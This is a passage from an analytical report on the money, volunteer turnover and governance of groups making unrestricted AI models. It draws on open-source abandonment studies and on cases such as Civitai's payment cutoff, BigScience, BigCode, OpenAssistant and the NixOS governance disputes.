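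The only known campaign was removed, but one case can't show that removal is the normal outcome. Even if that campaign had been drawn at random from all such attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval for the removal rate would run from 2.5% to 100%. It was far from a random draw, so the true rate could be below 2.5%. Including ordinary AI products that reached their Kickstarter targets would not improve the estimate, because their makers don't face the objections that led to this campaign's removal.

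### Subscriptions, tokens and investors

Monthly subscriptions suit a model-making group better than a single campaign because the group's costs recur. They can also support one person. In 404 Media's *How Makers of Nonconsensual AI Porn Make a Living on Patreon*, one maker told subscribers that their payments had become a livelihood. Patreon removed that account and two others after the reporter asked about them. The platform can therefore end a subscription, as it can a Kickstarter campaign, but the maker keeps the money already paid.

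Direct donations avoid the crowdfunding site, but Unstable Diffusion still needed a payment company to process cards. Donors also have little reason to give to a free model, since they get the same file whether or not they pay. Paid commissions solve that problem because the customer pays to have a particular model made. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored one from independent developers. But a commission lasts only as long as the customer's interest, and a project that depends on commissions starts to resemble a contractor.

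A group can also create a cryptocurrency token and sell it to supporters, as some start-ups in distributed training have done. This avoids the need for card companies, but many buyers want the price to rise, and it's hard to see why it would if the group gives its models away. Income from tokens is also likely to mostly stop for every project at once when the cryptocurrency market falls.

Venture capital brings in far more than any of these. Stability AI raised $101 million in the autumn of 2022, about 1,800 times what Unstable Diffusion's backers pledged a few weeks later. Even so, its founder later resigned as chief executive amid management chaos, and the company was left struggling to survive, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil*.

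Investors also expect a say. Unstable Diffusion complained in its pitch that investor pressure had led the last company releasing open image models to neuter its newest version. Yet investors had paid for the model the group started from. A group that accepts such investment will usually have to form a company and share control, and once it does, it is no longer a grassroots effort.

### Payment firms and Civitai

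Civitai, a large site where people share image models and generate pictures, is a test of how much pressure payment firms can exert. Many of its models come from hobbyists, but Civitai is a company backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so it had more money and better lawyers than any volunteer group.

In the spring of 2025, a company that processed Civitai's card payments objected to some of the site's content. Civitai banned certain kinds of adult material and put new limits on images of real people, but *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that this did not satisfy the processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that users would soon be unable to buy memberships or the site's currency with a card. The processor withdrew on 22 May, a day earlier than planned and without warning, according to Civitai's notice, *Credit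 Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Civitai promised cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week and a return of card payments the next month.

Soon afterwards, Civitai banned all content depicting real people. It cited stricter regulation, so pressure from the payment firm was not the only reason. Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, announced "temporary" restrictions on pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* described makers as running out of easy places to host their work.

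Civitai survived, and Plisio reports that the site switched to cryptocurrency. Plisio still treats it as a major source of models in 2026. It is unclear whether card payments came back as promised or how much income the site lost in the meantime. Plisio sells cryptocurrency payment services, so it has a reason to present the switch as the natural solution.

The processor was much more successful at changing what Civitai allowed than at closing it. Within weeks, Civitai gave up content it had defended for years. Its money came through a company that could drop it with little notice, and a richer site might have been just as vulnerable if it depended on the same few card networks.

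A volunteer who publishes a model for free has no payments to lose, but can still be affected by pressure on the site that hosts it. The host has to pay for staff and computers, and will usually remove a few controversial models rather than risk all its income. The volunteer can then publish the same file elsewhere, though fewer people may find it there.

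## Volunteers who leave and projects that depend on one person

A volunteer who publishes models for free can manage without donors or payment firms, but the project may still end when that person loses interest. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from open-source software, whose code anyone can read, change and share. Volunteers write much of it, and the sites that host it record who changed what and when.

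### Measuring how much depends on a few people

A project's truck factor is the smallest number of developers whose departure would put it in serious trouble. The name comes from asking how many developers would have to be hit by a truck before that happened. Core-team loss occurs when all the developers counted in a project's truck factor have left.

In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) estimated truck factors from change histories on GitHub. Their program treats the person who knows a file best as its main author, giving people credit for creating the file and for changing it more than others have. The truck factor is the size of the smallest group whose members are the main authors of at least half the files. If one person is the main author of 60 files out of 100, the truck factor is one. If three people are the main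 authors of 30 files each, it is two, because any two of them cover 60.

The researchers counted a developer as gone if the project's latest change came at least a year after that developer's last one. They illustrated the method with satis, a tool for PHP programmers, and gave its developers invented names:

- In January 2015, the truck factor was one. The core developer, Alice, was still active.
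- Alice made her last change in August 2015, and a colleague, Bob, made his in December.
- In January 2016, the truck factor was two, but the two core developers were Alice and Bob. Both had already left, so satis had lost its core team in December 2015.
- By January 2017, Charlotte had done enough work to count as a core developer, so the project had recovered.

Charlotte must have been working on satis for some time to qualify by January 2017, so people were still developing it during at least part of the year when it officially had no core team.

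The measure also leaves out all work except coding. Lange, Gibson and colleagues point out in *Invisible Labor* (2025) that volunteers also answer questions, mentor newcomers and organise meetings, often on private chat servers that leave no public record. A group could have five good programmers and still depend on the one person who runs the server and holds the passwords.

### Two studies with very different results

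Avelino and colleagues applied their method to 1,932 popular GitHub projects. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the work on 36,464 projects, most of them much less popular.

| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects studied | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost their core team at least once | 16% | 90% |
| Recovered, among those that lost it | 41% | 27% |
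| Lost it and did not recover, among all projects | 10% | 65% |

Both studies found that projects usually depend on very few people. In the popular sample, 57% of projects had a truck factor of one and another 25% had a truck factor of two. When a project recovered, a single new developer was usually responsible (86% of recoveries in the popular sample and 96% in the larger one). *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports that 81.7% of the public quantum computing projects in one survey relied on a single maintainer.

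A higher truck factor helps only if people leave independently of one another. When the same money or enthusiasm keeps everyone going, a whole team can leave almost as easily as one person. The Point Cloud Library, which processes 3D scans, had six core developers and more than 9,500 recorded changes. Five of the six had stopped contributing by May 2014, and the last stopped in June 2015. The non-profit organisation that had funded the project also stopped updating its website and social media accounts in 2014.

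Much of the gap between 16% and 90% comes from how the researchers chose their projects. Avelino and colleagues started with the 500 projects in each of six programming languages that had the most stars, GitHub's version of likes. They then removed about a third, including any labeled as unmaintained. Nourry and colleagues required only 20 stars, ten contributors and two years of history. A project with 20 stars has far fewer users who might take over when its developer leaves than a highly starred one.

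The two studies also define leaving differently. Suppose both developers of a two-person project stop work on the same day and nobody changes it again. Under the 2019 definition, developers have left only if the project's latest change came at least a year after their own, so neither has left and the project never lost its core team, although it is inactive. Nourry and colleagues counted anyone who made no changes for a year as gone, so by their definition the project did lose its core team. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from this difference and how much from the choice of projects.

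A year of inactivity is also an imperfect sign that someone has left. When Avelino and colleagues tested that cutoff, 18% of core developers had at some point paused for more than a year and then made another change. Nourry and colleagues cite a study of 18 projects in which developers who had abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. A core developer who takes 14 months off to raise a child and then returns could be counted as having left.

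The 16% figure is therefore too low an estimate of how often projects stop, and fewer projects fail than the 90% figure suggests. The larger sample is probably closer to a hobby AI group, since few such groups have as many users as a top-500 software project. But it leaves out projects with fewer than ten contributors, and so excludes nearly everyone who alters a model alone.

In the larger sample, 70% of first core-team losses came within three years, and the risk was highest in the first year. About 63% of all the projects had therefore lost their core team by the end of their third year. The 37% that had not is higher than the 22% expected if groups lasted two years on average. Even so, a group with a three-year training project would more likely than not lose its core team before finishing. A new group's odds are probably worse, because many never attract ten contributors.

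The studies disagree about whether the projects that recover are younger or older. Among the popular projects, those that recovered were younger when they lost their core team, at a median of three years compared with four for those that did not, but in the larger sample they were older. Nourry and colleagues suggest that older projects have had more time to attract users who might revive them. That would explain the disagreement if nearly all the popular projects already had plenty of users, so extra years no longer helped.

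### Finished, dormant or abandoned

A project with no recent changes may simply be finished. Coelho, Valente and colleagues (2020), in *Is this GitHub Project Maintained?*, trained a program to recognise unmaintained projects and then checked its results with the owners. Of 133 projects that looked unmaintained, the owners considered 41% finished and planned to fix only important bugs. They had given up on another 31% and advised people to use something else. They were still adding features to 15%.

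The same researchers followed 2,927 active projects, again popular ones, and found that 16% became unmaintained within a year. If that rate stayed constant, about 59% would still be maintained after three years. In the larger truck factor sample, 37% of projects kept their core team that long. The two studies measured different things, but together they give a plausible range for the three-year survival of a group that has already attracted some support.

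The number of projects counted as abandoned can depend heavily on how long a project must go without changes to qualify. *Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) examines scientific software, which often goes quiet between grants or papers. It counts 18,030 projects as abandoned with a cutoff of one month, but only 8,010 with a cutoff of 36 months.

They also examined 750 projects that had become active again. Of these, 32% recovered and then declined again, which was the most common outcome, and about 28% recovered for good. In another 11.5%, the apparent revival was only automated activity or a single burst of work. They chose well-known projects where possible, so obscure ones may do worse. A revival, like a period of inactivity, is therefore weak evidence of whether a project will last.

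*MALTA* (2026) cites a survey of developers in which the two most common reasons for archiving, or formally closing, a project were that alternatives had overtaken it and that it had evolved into a successor. Users lose little in either case, so an abandonment rate that includes such projects exaggerates the damage that departures cause.

### Do these rates apply to AI models?

Losing the core team is much less serious for a finished model than for ordinary software. Software needs regular maintenance because the systems around it change and users keep finding bugs, but a downloaded model keeps working without maintenance.

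Most people who publish models seem to treat them as finished from the start. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Franch and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 380,000 models. The median model had one author, 71% had fewer than five recorded changes, and the paper classed 83.5% as low-maintenance. The median gap between changes was 27 minutes, which suggests that people typically upload a model in one sitting and then leave it alone. The standards of the truck factor studies are a poor fit for models that still work, because they would count nearly all of these projects as having lost their core team within a day or so.

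Models fall behind newer ones, and users follow the new releases. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) called this pattern "nomadic" in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*. They collected data on 1.12 million models on Hugging Face from May 2022 to December 2024, along with every comment and proposed change. Only 8.5% of the models had attracted any discussion. Activity around a model lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people.

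The researchers then followed groups of users with a shared interest, such as people running models with MLX, Apple's software for AI on its own chips. Comments surged when a new model came out, usually dropped to zero, and surged again around the next release. The same pattern appeared among models tagged for role-playing and those tagged "not for all audiences", Hugging Face's label for adult and other sensitive material. These categories overlap with unrestricted models, but many models in them refuse some requests.

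Larger groups of users did not last longer. Among models with at least ten contributors to the discussion, activity tended to fall more steeply in larger groups. In ordinary open-source software, more popular projects usually last longer. One reason for the difference is that models are easier to replace. Moving a website to a new programming framework can take longer than its developers spent using the old one, whereas someone who wants a better model can download it.

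Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, draw the same contrast with traditional software, whose communities usually form around a stable project with long-term rules for running it. They also note that most open language models involve little outside collaboration before release. After release, outsiders can do little except use the model, report problems or make a new version.

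Activity around each model faded, but activity across the whole site grew rapidly. People posted nearly nine times as many comments in the last three months of the data as in the first three, while the number of comments per model hardly changed. This is strong evidence that short-lived interest in each model is not a sign that supply is about to end. It is also consistent with a supply that depends on a steady stream of company releases, since each release gives people who move from model to model a new one to move to.

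The study misses conversations on Discord, Reddit and other forums, an important limitation that the researchers acknowledge. If a group worked together on a chat server for five years and published 20 models, each with a few weeks of comments on Hugging Face, the data would show 20 short-lived communities. A lack of comments on a model's page is also a poor indication of how much people use it, because they can download the model without commenting.

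One exception was an image model that a single hobbyist had adapted from Stable Diffusion and that could produce sexual pictures. It was among the models with the most sustained discussion. Castaño and colleagues had earlier counted 185 changes to it, the most of any of the 100 most popular models, excluding automated updates. One enthusiastic person can evidently maintain a model better than many companies do, but the project still depends on that person.

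The tools and datasets used to make models are much more like ordinary software. An AI engineer interviewed for *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025) had relied on a tool for labelling training data until its volunteer developer graduated. Nobody maintained it afterwards, and eventually it would install only with a list of old software versions that the engineer had kept on a personal computer. Model files can have similar problems if programs stop supporting their old format, although people have a reason to keep supporting a popular one.

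Losing the core team of volunteers is a serious problem for shared tools, shared datasets and training projects that take years. It matters far less to people who modify released models, since each of them can start without taking over anyone else's work.

The supply could still be more fragile than the number of producers suggests. Hugging Face (2026) reports that in 2025 the 200 most downloaded models on its site accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, and that about half of the site's more than two million models had fewer than 200 downloads each. If a few skilled people make most of the unrestricted models that anyone uses, their departure would matter more than the loss of hundreds of others. Policymakers would therefore learn more from a truck factor for the whole supply than from one for each project. It would be the number of producers who would have to stop before users noticed that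 new models were worse or slower to appear.

### Why volunteers leave

Lange and colleagues note that little research examines why experienced volunteers leave. Much more research covers newcomers, and one study they cite found that only about 20% of newcomers become long-term contributors. Newcomers tend to leave if they get few replies, little recognition and no clear idea of what they are expected to do. These problems can arise even when everyone supports the project's purpose, so a group making unrestricted models would have them too. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained its own language models, also had trouble keeping people.

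Lack of time is probably the most common reason volunteers leave. Avelino and colleagues asked developers who had taken over abandoned projects what had made the work difficult. Of the 27 who answered, 26% named lack of time, 19% could not get access to the project's main files, 7% mentioned unfriendly maintainers, and 7% said they had no financial support. These developers stayed, so the survey probably understates how often the same problems drive others away.

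Burnout comes partly from the time the work takes and partly from other people's demands. A popular free project attracts users who want help, and its maintainers may start to feel they are running an unpaid support desk. Lange and colleagues interviewed 19 contributors to open-source projects and concluded that much of the work that keeps people involved, such as encouragement and mentoring, goes unrecognised. They recruited from projects that had won grants, which are probably better organised than a typical hobby group. Burnout should be less of a problem for a producer who uploads a model and ignores the comments.

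Paid work can also draw volunteers away. Some people contribute to open-source software hoping it will lead to a job, which Lange and colleagues call "hope labor". If it does, the project may lose one of its best people. Work on unrestricted models demonstrates useful skills, but some employers would not want to see it on a CV, so the volunteers with the best prospects in industry have a reason to leave early or work under another name.

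Legal fear and harassment could matter more for unrestricted models than for most software. The hobbyist behind the heavily revised image model published it while acknowledging in its description that some of the models it was built from came from a leak and that people might consider their training data illegal. Artists' objections helped end Unstable Diffusion's Kickstarter campaign, but the group carried on. These two cases suggest that committed people can put up with a lot of legal risk and hostility. But they are a biased sample, because anyone frightened off before publishing would have left no model to study. It is unclear how often fear or harassment makes people leave.

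In the 2019 survey, 53% of the developers who had taken over abandoned projects did so because they used the software themselves. Using an old model gives people little reason to rescue it, because anyone unhappy with it can switch to a newer one for free.

### Can AI agents replace missing volunteers?

Most of these figures predate the wide use of AI agents, programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out work such as writing and testing code. If agents can do the work of volunteers who leave, turnover should matter much less. This idea has some support, since even in 2023 two of the most prolific authors on Hugging Face were automated programs.

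In *From Conversation to Contribution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected saved conversations between developers and AI coding assistants from 1,240 open-source projects, most of them small. In the 608 projects they could compare before and after the first recorded use of AI, the average number of changes fell from 19.2 a month to 7.7, and the median number of active contributors stayed at one. The median time to resolve a reported problem rose from about a week to 50 days.

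In the more mature projects, activity rose briefly after developers adopted AI and then declined. This counts against the idea that an AI assistant is enough to keep a small project going. It doesn't show that AI caused the decline, because hobby projects tend to fade anyway and people may turn to an assistant when they are already unusually enthusiastic. The average number of contributors rose slightly, from 1.4 to 1.7, but there was no comparable increase in the more mature projects.

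AI has caused a different problem for larger projects by making it easy for strangers to submit poor work. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than two million proposed changes and problem reports from 294 widely used projects. Submissions rose in 2025, but maintainers accepted a smaller share of them. For people who contributed only once, the acceptance rate was 18% lower than a model based on earlier trends predicted. The makers of cURL, a data transfer tool, ended a six-year programme of rewards for finding security flaws after AI-generated reports reduced the share of valid reports from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

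Some maintainers have responded by refusing contributions from strangers. Afroz and colleagues quote a mailing list message in which a volunteer said that several groups in the Python community were taking a year off because of burnout. Closing a project to outsiders saves its maintainers time but keeps out people who might have replaced them. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* raises a related worry, that agents could take over the simple tasks newcomers learn from.

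AI can help with the reviewing too, but it has not clearly reduced the total work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied what happened when GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in 2025. Maintainers dealt with human contributions faster, but the number of submissions rose sharply, and submissions from automated programs took longer to review. Over time, the number of human contributions declined while the number of automated ones stayed high.

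People also do much of the maintenance on code written by AI agents. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) compared AI-written files with human-written ones across 3,238 recorded changes. The AI-written files needed significantly less maintenance, but humans did about 83% of that maintenance.

These studies use data from 2025 and early 2026, and newer agents may do better. Most of them also describe a problem that someone producing unrestricted models alone doesn't have, because that person has no strangers' contributions to review and no community to consult. If an agent saves them ten hours a week, they keep all ten. The open-source evidence therefore probably understates how useful agents are to hobbyists.

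AI agents could make a project more dependent on its current developer but also easier for somebody else to take over. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) simulated what would happen to the truck factors of 24 projects if AI wrote part of their code. Of the 87 estimates that changed, 86 fell, by a median of two developers, because fewer people would know the code well. But if a newcomer can ask an agent to explain unfamiliar code, it matters less that nobody remembers writing it.

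AI agents supply labour, but a shortage of labour is only one reason volunteer projects stop. Agents don't supply the chips for a large training run or replace lost donors, and running capable agents itself costs money or computing power. They can't save much work on altering a released model. They could save far more on the years of data preparation and programming behind a pretrained model, but a group would still have to pay for the training.

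Trust is also hard to automate. According to *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026), the scarce resource in software development is shifting from writing code to coordination, which means deciding which problems matter and which changes to accept. Somebody has to make those decisions in a way that other members will accept, and somebody has to hold the passwords and donations. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, allow AI-assisted contributions but require a human to sign off on them and take legal responsibility. If a core developer disappears with the only access to a project's accounts, an AI agent is locked out too, like the 19% of new maintainers who could not get into the main files.

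A volunteer can avoid that obstacle by copying the public files and starting again under another name, and agents make this easier. Agents are therefore more likely to help new people continue the supply of unrestricted models than to keep an existing group together. The clearest test would be to repeat the truck factor studies on projects that lose their core teams from 2026 onwards. If agents can replace missing volunteers, the share of projects that recover should be far higher than the 27% to 41% in the earlier studies.

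## How volunteer groups make decisions, break up and fork

Governance collapse happens when a group can no longer make decisions that its members accept. It can stop a group that still has money, volunteers and working passwords.

A governance collapse can look like other endings from outside. When a group runs out of money or loses a key person, its members may still agree on what to do next but lack the money, skills or access to do it. A group that closes on purpose has made a decision most members accept, even if some regret it. A new donor can rescue a group short of money, and a capable recruit can replace a lost developer. Neither helps much after a governance collapse, because the members will disagree about who controls the donation or appoints the recruit.

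Someone who quits after an argument leaves the same trace in a project's change history as someone who got bored, so studies of core-team loss can't separate the two causes. Linuxiac's *113 Void Linux Packages Orphaned Following AI Policy Dispute* (2026) describes a contributor to Void Linux, a version of the Linux operating system, who stepped away after a dispute over AI-generated content, leaving 113 software packages without a maintainer.

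### Who decides in an open model project

The best evidence on how people run open language-model projects comes from Linåker and colleagues, who interviewed 17 developers from 14 such projects. They found five arrangements. In one, a single company decides everything, as Meta did with its Llama models. In another, a single research institute does. In a third, several institutes share the work under a grant agreement, as ten German organisations did for OpenGPT-X. The other two are what the study calls grassroots projects, in which many volunteers take part. A non-profit organisation sponsors the work in one of these arrangements, and a company does in the other.

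None of the five is a volunteer group without a sponsor. Some of the projects the study counts as grassroots would not qualify if the definition excluded projects controlled by a company.

The grassroots projects usually combined a small core group with open participation. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, had about 100 active members and more than 3,500 passive ones on its Discord server. Its founders made the critical decisions about training its Bielik models. Other members built tools for collecting data and checking its quality, and gave more than 60,000 answers to surveys about toxic text. EleutherAI, by then a non-profit, kept firm control of two software tools because thousands of people relied on them, but it let members start their own projects in its chat channels. It sometimes asked a volunteer to lead an official project because no staff member had time.

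Pretraining needs more central control than later work because the whole group depends on a single run. Someone has to settle the data, model size and start date before training begins, and a mistake can waste the whole budget. Few people have the expertise to help, and a SpeakLeash developer said it would be "very unoptimized to have like 300 people involved". After the model is released, contributors can each alter their own copy without asking anyone, and a bad version doesn't affect the other copies.

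The study is a better guide to how successful projects organise themselves than to why they succeed. The researchers looked for mature projects "beyond hobby-level", mostly among the makers of heavily downloaded models, and they acknowledge that failed and less visible efforts may be missing. Many failed groups may also have had a small core and an open chat server. One interviewee, from the Chinese company Ant Group, said many open-source AI projects vanish after a month or two.

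### BigScience and government by committee

BigScience was the largest attempt to pretrain a language model with volunteers. It began in January 2021 with a request for time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and Hugging Face coordinated the work. It aimed to build a multilingual model with around 100 billion parameters that people outside a few rich laboratories could help design. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the participants' own account of the project, reports that more than 1,200 people registered and that direct contributions to the published work could be traced to 365 of them, about 30%.

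The volunteers divided into 30 working groups on subjects such as data, engineering and law. The groups were meant to decide by consensus, which required them to address every concern from people who were affected by a decision or had relevant expertise before moving on. The project also wrote an ethical charter. Discussions about values were emotional, and few people took part until there was a first draft. The organisers adopted the charter through a questionnaire, which left less room for nuance but reached people who had no time for the meetings.

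An EleutherAI developer told Linåker and colleagues that committees were "not a great way to govern a research project". The developer said they took a lot of time and produced compromise where the project needed agreement. This is one person's view, and EleutherAI works differently from BigScience, but BigScience's own participants concede much of it. Akiki and colleagues write that when consensus was slow and a deadline was close, Hugging Face often solved the problem by assigning its own staff. They doubt the project would have achieved as much without this help. In a closing survey, participants asked for "a bit more steering".

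The case for the committees is that BigScience aimed to do more than build a model. Akiki and colleagues say that far fewer people could have trained one from an existing dataset, but that this would have defeated the project's aim of including people whom AI developers usually ignore. The project also produced at least 16 papers and several follow-up projects. Almost 70% of survey respondents said they would join another such project, though only 24 people responded and they were probably among the most enthusiastic participants.

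Both sides can be right because they judge the project by different goals. The criticism is convincing for a group that only wants to publish a model, because such a group would gain little from 30 working groups and could lose a year to them.

BigScience was also run less collectively than it looked. According to Linåker and colleagues, between 12 and 45 Hugging Face employees worked on it full time, and only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. The final say belonged to the company's chief scientific officer, who could settle the volunteers' debates in time to meet the computing grant's deadline.

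Its successor, BigCode, made this authority explicit. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow signed an agreement to build models that write computer code, then invited researchers to join. *The BigCode Project Governance Card*, by Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023), describes a steering committee, led by one person from each company, that broke ties when a working group could not agree.

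| | BigScience | BigCode |
|---|---|---|
| People who joined | Over 1,200 registered | 675 |
| Sponsors' staff | 12 to 45 people full time | Equivalent of 6 people full time |
| Final say | Hugging Face's chief scientific officer | Committee led by the two companies |
| Computers | French public supercomputer | The two companies' own clusters |
| Time to main model | About 18 months from the project's start | About 7 months from its announcement |

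BigCode was faster, but this is only weak evidence that firmer control helped. Its main model was much smaller, with 15.5 billion parameters, and ServiceNow had spent several months collecting data before the announcement. BigCode also admitted only people with a professional research background who could commit time. Even so, Hughes and colleagues estimate that volunteers put in at least as many hours as the companies' staff, so firmer control evidently did not drive them away.

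BigScience ended as planned, with a closing workshop in May 2022, and released its model, BLOOM, in July. Its methods and some of its people carried on in BigCode.

### Why OpenAssistant closed

OpenAssistant's volunteers created training data for an alternative to ChatGPT instead of pretraining a model, which would have cost more. The data consisted of human feedback on how a chatbot should answer. The project began in January 2023. On 24 October its founder, Yannic Kilcher, announced in a video that it was shutting down, according to Willison's short blog post *YouTube*. Running the infrastructure and the moderation teams had become more work than the organisers could justify.

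The organisers chose to close the organisation while its governance still worked. They declared victory because other teams had used the dataset to train their own models. The organisation lasted less than ten months, but its work continued to contribute to new models.

Willison's post is second-hand and gives no costs, so it is hard to know how close the project came to surviving. But the reason for closing is familiar, since much of the burden in both OpenAssistant and BigScience came from looking after a large number of people. Hugging Face paid a full-time and a part-time programme manager for BigScience, and Akiki and colleagues strongly recommend that similar projects pay for such roles early. A volunteer group that can't afford them may be better off staying small.

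### NixOS loses two teams

NixOS, another version of Linux, is a much better-documented case of a volunteer community that stopped trusting its leaders. Its software comes from Nixpkgs, a vast collection of packages maintained mostly by volunteers. In *Dazed and confused*, a comment on the news site LWN, joepie91 (2025) described about five years of trying to get the community's governance problems resolved.

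In 2024 the Nix community tried to fix its problems with a constitution and an elected Steering Committee. Members cast 450 ballots in the first election, a turnout of 56%, according to the Nix Election Committee's *Results for the Nix Steering Committee Election 2024* (2024). A maintainer who had won a seat on the committee later complained, in *Stepping down from the Nix team*, that people loosely linked to those who had demanded radical change were still attacking the team that develops Nix, the project's central tool.

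The new system broke down over moderation in September 2025, when five of the seven NixOS moderators resigned together. *A statement from members of the moderation team* accused the Steering Committee of stalling some decisions, pressing for action against particular people, and trying to remove moderators and appoint one whom the team had rejected. The moderators wrote that the constitution gave them no meaningful way to challenge this.

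One committee member replied that the moderators had followed their own opinions instead of the code of conduct and had refused to answer to the only body with authority over them. He also objected to making elected people accountable to unelected ones. Outsiders can't determine who behaved worse because most of the evidence is private. But this was a governance collapse and more than a quarrel, because the two sides clearly disagreed about who had final authority.

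The moderators had called on the whole committee to resign, and at least two members refused. More than 80 people then signed a *Call for full re-election of the Steering Committee*. The committee held two formal votes of no confidence in itself, both with the same result, and someone called the committee "deadlocked" in a reply.

An election that was already due gave people a way out of the conflict. The community had lost confidence in its leaders, but most of its voters still took part. The Nix Election Committee's *Results for the second Nix Steering Committee election 2025* (2025) reported 443 ballots, almost as many as the year before. Five of the seven seats changed hands or came up for renewal, and one of the moderators who had resigned won a seat.

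Replacing the moderators took much longer. According to Sørensen's *Stepping Back from the NixOS Moderation Bootstrap Process* (2026), the new committee approved an interim team in December 2025 and wanted a permanent one by April 2026, but it only confirmed the interim team in April and then extended its term to August. Sørensen, a committee member who had voted against the plan, also objected to draft rules under which a banned person would need current package developers to vouch for an appeal. If the committee ignored the appeal for three months, the ban would stand. Sørensen describes having been a target of earlier moderators, so the account is not neutral, but the delays are easy to check against the dates.

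A second team failed that summer. Four people had formed the Nixpkgs core team in September 2025 to settle disputes about the package collection. One left in November after joining the Steering Committee, and another left in January, according to a participant in the forum thread *The SC's role in the disbandment of the Nixpkgs core team*. The remaining two gave up in August 2026.

In ten months, the Nixpkgs core team had brought in 19 people with permission to approve changes and got members with very different views to accept a policy on AI contributions. It had also ruled that companies could not have their own teams inside the project. Bantev (2026), whose employer had asked for such a team, reports in *How to set up and run a Nixpkgs team* that everyone involved immediately agreed with the decision. Bantev was writing on the employer's blog, so this is decent evidence that people who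 lost a decision could still accept it.

The Nixpkgs core team said it disbanded because of burnout and poor recruitment, with only one person actively applying to join. It also blamed the Steering Committee for micromanagement and slow replies. Linuxiac's *Nixpkgs Core Team Dissolves, Leaving Governance Duties Without a Direct Owner* reports that John Ericson, a committee member, called the micromanagement charge "objectively false" and said the team had barely appeared on the committee's agenda. This doesn't answer the complaint about slow replies, since a team that is rarely on the agenda may be waiting for decisions. Another committee member wrote in *Steering Committee Report* (2026) that creating the core team had been one of the best things to happen to the community for quite a while.

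Despite the resignations, the project kept releasing software. *NixOS 26.11 released* (Scrumplex and yayayayaka, 2026) announced a new version on 3 December, with 73,910 changes from 3,348 contributors since the previous release. The project had also added 8,486 packages.

This is probably because package maintenance needs few central decisions. The maintainer of a music player can update it while the leadership argues about bans. People who modify released AI models can also work independently, and they need one another even less. A group planning a pretraining run has to decide together, because half of it can't start the run while the other half debates the data.

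### Can a community always fork?

Open-source developers traditionally respond to bad leadership by forking the project. Anyone who dislikes the leaders can copy the code and continue elsewhere, so on this view a dispute can divide a community but never destroy it.

The argument works well for published code, datasets and weights, which both halves of a divided group would keep. But much of what a group needs to make its next model can't be copied. If most of BigScience's volunteers had left in 2021, they could have taken the code and documents, but not the time on Jean Zay, because only Hugging Face dealt with its administrators. BigCode's main model took about 320,000 chip-hours to train, or about 26 days on the 512 chips in Hugging Face's cluster. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, a breakaway group would need around $640,000 to repeat the run, more than eleven times what Unstable Diffusion's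 backers pledged. BigCode also kept some of its data private. Anyone who accepted the terms could download a 6.4-terabyte dataset, but only the project's stewards could use the 102 terabytes of raw files it came from.

Money, accounts and reputation also stay with the original project. Only one side can keep the original donation account, domain name and chat server, and newcomers who search for the old name will find that side. A founder who owns these has a large advantage, even if most active members leave.

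A split also divides the members. Suppose one member can run a training job, another holds the donations and a third manages the servers. If each picks a side at random, there is a three in four chance that neither side gets all three. Friends tend to leave together, so one side probably has a better chance than this of keeping all three, but the other side may then have nobody who can do the work.

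A fork is weak evidence of recovery. It would be stronger evidence if, a year later, the fork had its own money and was publishing work that people used. In *I'm just sad*, Baughn (2025) asked LWN's readers for an alternative to NixOS after its moderators resigned. An editor pointed to an article about NixOS's spin-offs but was not sure how they had fared since. NixOS still attracted thousands of contributors. In this case, most people seem to have preferred a badly governed project with all the packages to starting again.

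People who only alter released models have little to divide, so a split hardly slows them down. Forking makes published files almost indestructible and plausibly does the same for the supply of altered models, but it does not make an organisation that pretrains models indestructible.

### Disputes over what to forbid

Groups that make unrestricted models have the extra problem of needing rules when many of their members joined because they disliked other people's. Even Unstable Diffusion ruled out images of children, and any large chat server has to decide what members may post. A banned member can accuse the group of doing what it criticises AI companies for.

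A group could avoid some of these arguments by agreeing on a short list of prohibitions before anyone joins. Agreeing later would be harder, since even BigScience's members, who broadly shared the same values, found their charter difficult to write. BigScience and BigCode both published models under licences that restrict harmful uses, which for BigCode included generating malware. A group that objects to such restrictions would probably struggle to find a similar sponsor, so it would lack the paid staff and final authority that kept those projects moving.

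Linåker and colleagues say little about how open projects settle such questions. They call it striking that, apart from copyright and data licensing, responsible use and safety hardly came up in their interviews. They spoke mainly to developers rather than ordinary contributors, who might remember more disagreements.

Anonymity makes elections harder. NixOS could list 1,010 eligible voters, but a group whose members hide their identities can't easily tell ten people from one person with ten accounts. It can get around this by giving votes only to accounts with a record of useful work. A pseudonym doesn't necessarily prevent trust, since the community knew several NixOS moderators by their usernames. Trusting a pseudonymous member with money is riskier, because the others can't easily sue someone they can't identify.

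Legal risk makes it harder for a group to decide whether to register as a legal entity. BigScience never did. Akiki and colleagues say this let people from industry join without much oversight from their employers, which would matter even more to someone working on unrestricted models. But it meant the project couldn't pay contributors or cover expenses such as licensing fees. A registered group can hold money and hire people, but regulators and anyone who wants to sue can also find it more easily.

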